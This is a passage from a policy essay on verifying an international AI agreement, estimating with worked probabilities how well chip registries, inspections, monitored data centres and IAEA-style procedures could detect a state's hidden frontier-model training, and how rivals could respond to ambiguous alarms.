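In the example, State A could instead train the model at a declared data centre. The chip count would then be useless, but work accounting could detect the project. If a year passed with no sign of it, the chance of a hidden model would be 8%. The equivalent figure for a hidden site is 10%, so State A would do better to use a hidden site. Even perfect work accounting would not change the figure for a hidden site.

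If the rival instead improved its chip count so that it caught 60% of hidden sites, finding nothing would leave a chance of just under 7% there. But State A could then move the project to a declared data centre, where the chance is still 8%, so the rival has to improve both checks to gain much.

A stolen or already finished model is even harder to find, because it may run on too few chips for either check to detect. The only other evidence comes from insiders and intelligence, and if they report nothing, there is still about a 14% chance that such a model exists.

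Baker and colleagues note two exceptions to the rule. A state may choose a riskier route if the safest one is too expensive, and it may combine small violations. State A might hide 200,000 chips and also use the unexplained 2% of its declared computing, each amount small enough to pass its own check. To guard against this, they suggest setting the limit for each check at, say, half the overall limit.

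Proposals for AI agreements don't always have the emphasis this rule suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals and found more attention to controlling chips already under monitoring than to finding hidden ones. Yet they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous models require less compute.

### What to do about an ambiguous sign

Suppose only the chip count raises an alarm. Under the hidden-site assumptions, the chance of a hidden model rises from 20% to 39%. An alarm from insiders alone would raise it to only 25%, but alarms from both the chip count and intelligence would raise it to 71%. At 39%, State A is probably honest, but the chance of a hidden model is too high for the rival to ignore.

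Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity, beginning with a request for clarification. If 200,000 chips seem to be missing, State A might answer that they are stored in a warehouse until they can be connected to power, and give the address. Past arms control agreements set up standing commissions for this kind of question, so that states could ask without making an accusation.

If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the rival can inspect the warehouse, check more chips against the registry, or rerun more of one company's jobs. The IAEA sometimes has a nuclear plant repeat its whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. The prospect of such an investigation also gives operators a reason to keep good records.

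The rival could next demand closer monitoring than the agreement normally allows. For example, a test that usually shows only pass or fail might also show the score. More people might read the logs, starting with State A's own employees, who may already have access to them.

Suspension is the most drastic of these steps. At $2 per chip-hour, shutting down all 5,000,000 chips would cost State A about $240 million a day, while shutting down one site with 200,000 chips would cost about $10 million. Suspension would stop a violation only at the sites that were shut down, so it is a sensible response to unexplained traffic at a known data centre but would not help find missing chips, which could keep running elsewhere.

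Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty for suspicions that are never resolved, so that a state can't build up a serious violation from a series of ambiguous ones. This seems fair only if State A had a real chance to explain itself, since an honest state would sometimes be penalised too.

The rival must also be willing to use its rights. In theory the IAEA can demand a special inspection, but Kelley finds that it has hardly used this power in some 50 years, with only two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Demanding one could cause a major crisis, so the agency prefers informal "transparency visits" that both sides can call voluntary. An AI agreement should include a few routine inspections each year that need no stated suspicion, so that the rival can visit a worrying site without accusing anyone.

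### False alarms, and who decides

With four sources and a 10% false-alarm rate for each, an honest State A has a 34% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year, and an 88% chance over five years. Given the 20% chance that State A is hiding a model at a secret site, it would still be honest in about two-thirds of the years with an alarm.

The rival could wait for alarms from two different sources before acting. This would cut an honest state's yearly risk to 5%, but a project at a hidden site would set off two alarms only 28% of the time, compared with 72% for at least one. A better rule is to ask questions after one alarm and reserve more demanding steps for two alarms with separate origins. The rival should also record how each alarm was resolved. If nine out of ten turn out to be bookkeeping errors, it should give the next one less weight.

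The IAEA verifies nuclear activities and mainly leaves enforcement to states, usually by reporting to the UN Security Council. Its director general has said that the agency can't give assurance that Iran's programme is exclusively peaceful until Iran helps resolve the outstanding questions, but governments decide on any punishment. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. Two AI rivals would probably have to do the same, especially if they were the United States and China, since either could veto a Security Council resolution.

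Each government would be judging its main competitor and might want a particular answer. Analysts should therefore write down their estimate, and the evidence that would change it, before officials discuss how to respond. A joint commission could publish the facts that both sides accept, such as the number of chips still missing, even if they disagree about the explanation.

A government can still reject a finding. Kelley recounts that by 2003 the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme, and the invasion went ahead anyway.

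### Three packages

The checks available to the rival determine how strong a claim it can support. Published proposals already contain most of what an inspection regime would need. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include rerunning declared jobs.

The estimates below use the same formula as before for a hidden model's lead. They assume that State A's best declared model took 10^27 FLOP and that a secret project spent 90 days improving a copy of it. The numbers of unseen chips are invented:

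| Package | Chips that could work unseen | Possible lead | Strongest claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available now: trade records, satellites, company certificates, insiders, intelligence | 1,500,000 | 6 to 10 months | Probably no model above 195 hours |
| With inspections: also a chip registry, short-notice visits and interviews | 700,000 | 4 to 7 months | Probably no model above 100 hours |
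| With monitored data centres: also gateways, audit rooms and power meters | 300,000 | 2 to 4 months | Probably no model above 57 hours |

The first package is weak mainly because the rival can't see what the declared chips are used for. State A could hide 500,000 chips and also divert a million from its known data centres, perhaps without customers noticing, so it might not need a hidden site.

Inspections could reduce the number of hidden chips to 200,000. Questioning staff and comparing logs might limit secret work at known sites to the equivalent of 500,000 chips. Monitoring the data centres would reduce this to the unexplained 2%, equivalent to 100,000 chips.

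The first package could begin almost immediately, and the second could begin once the two states agreed on access. The third relies on largely untested equipment and is probably years away.

None of the three could confirm the 32-hour ceiling in the sample clause. The promise is still worth having, because a leak could prove it false, but the rival shouldn't treat it as verified. If both states want a ceiling that physical evidence can support, they have to set it higher or build better monitoring.

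Monitoring can't reveal a model that State A finished before monitoring began, but the declared models keep improving. If State A stops working on a hidden model with a six-month lead, the declared models should catch up in about six months. State A would have to keep training in secret to preserve the lead, which would give the rival new chances to detect the secret training.

### Can anyone rule out hidden software?

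A sceptic would say these percentages are irrelevant, because no inspector can search every hard drive in a country or rule out a stolen model. Koopmanschap and Barten's doubts about finding ever smaller hidden sites support part of this objection. Baker and colleagues add that a frontier model may be dangerous even when it runs on only a few chips.

The sceptic is right about the unlimited claim that State A has nothing better. The rival should never say that it has verified that. A claim with a size limit and a date is much easier to support, and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) shows how much difference the size makes. It estimates how many inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one part of a scattered secret cluster within two years:

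| Size of the secret run | Sites with 16 chips each | Sites with 2,048 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,112 | 329 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,649 | 329 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 267 | 77 |

If inspectors recognised a hidden cluster on only half of their visits, the largest figure would rise to about 48,000 inspections. The US workplace safety regulator makes roughly 30,000 a year. Ruling out a 10^27 run takes a few hundred inspections, which two large states could manage.

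These figures assume that inspectors have two years and know how many chips each site holds. To get the same result in three months for a 10^27 run on 16-chip sites, inspectors would have to make 534 visits in those three months. That would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible.

With monitored data centres, the rival's statement might read:

> "We found no indication that State A carried out an undeclared training run above 10^27 FLOP between 1 December and 1 March. We think it unlikely that State A held a model with a time horizon above 57 hours on 1 March, unless it stole one or found a much better training method."

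Whether a possible error of four months is acceptable depends on what the declaration is for. It is tolerable if the two states want a warning before one of them gets a year ahead, but if a lead of a few weeks would let one side break into the other's military networks, the statement gives little assurance. The statement also quickly becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient, so the rival should lower the FLOP limit at each renewal and treat any statement older than three months as expired.
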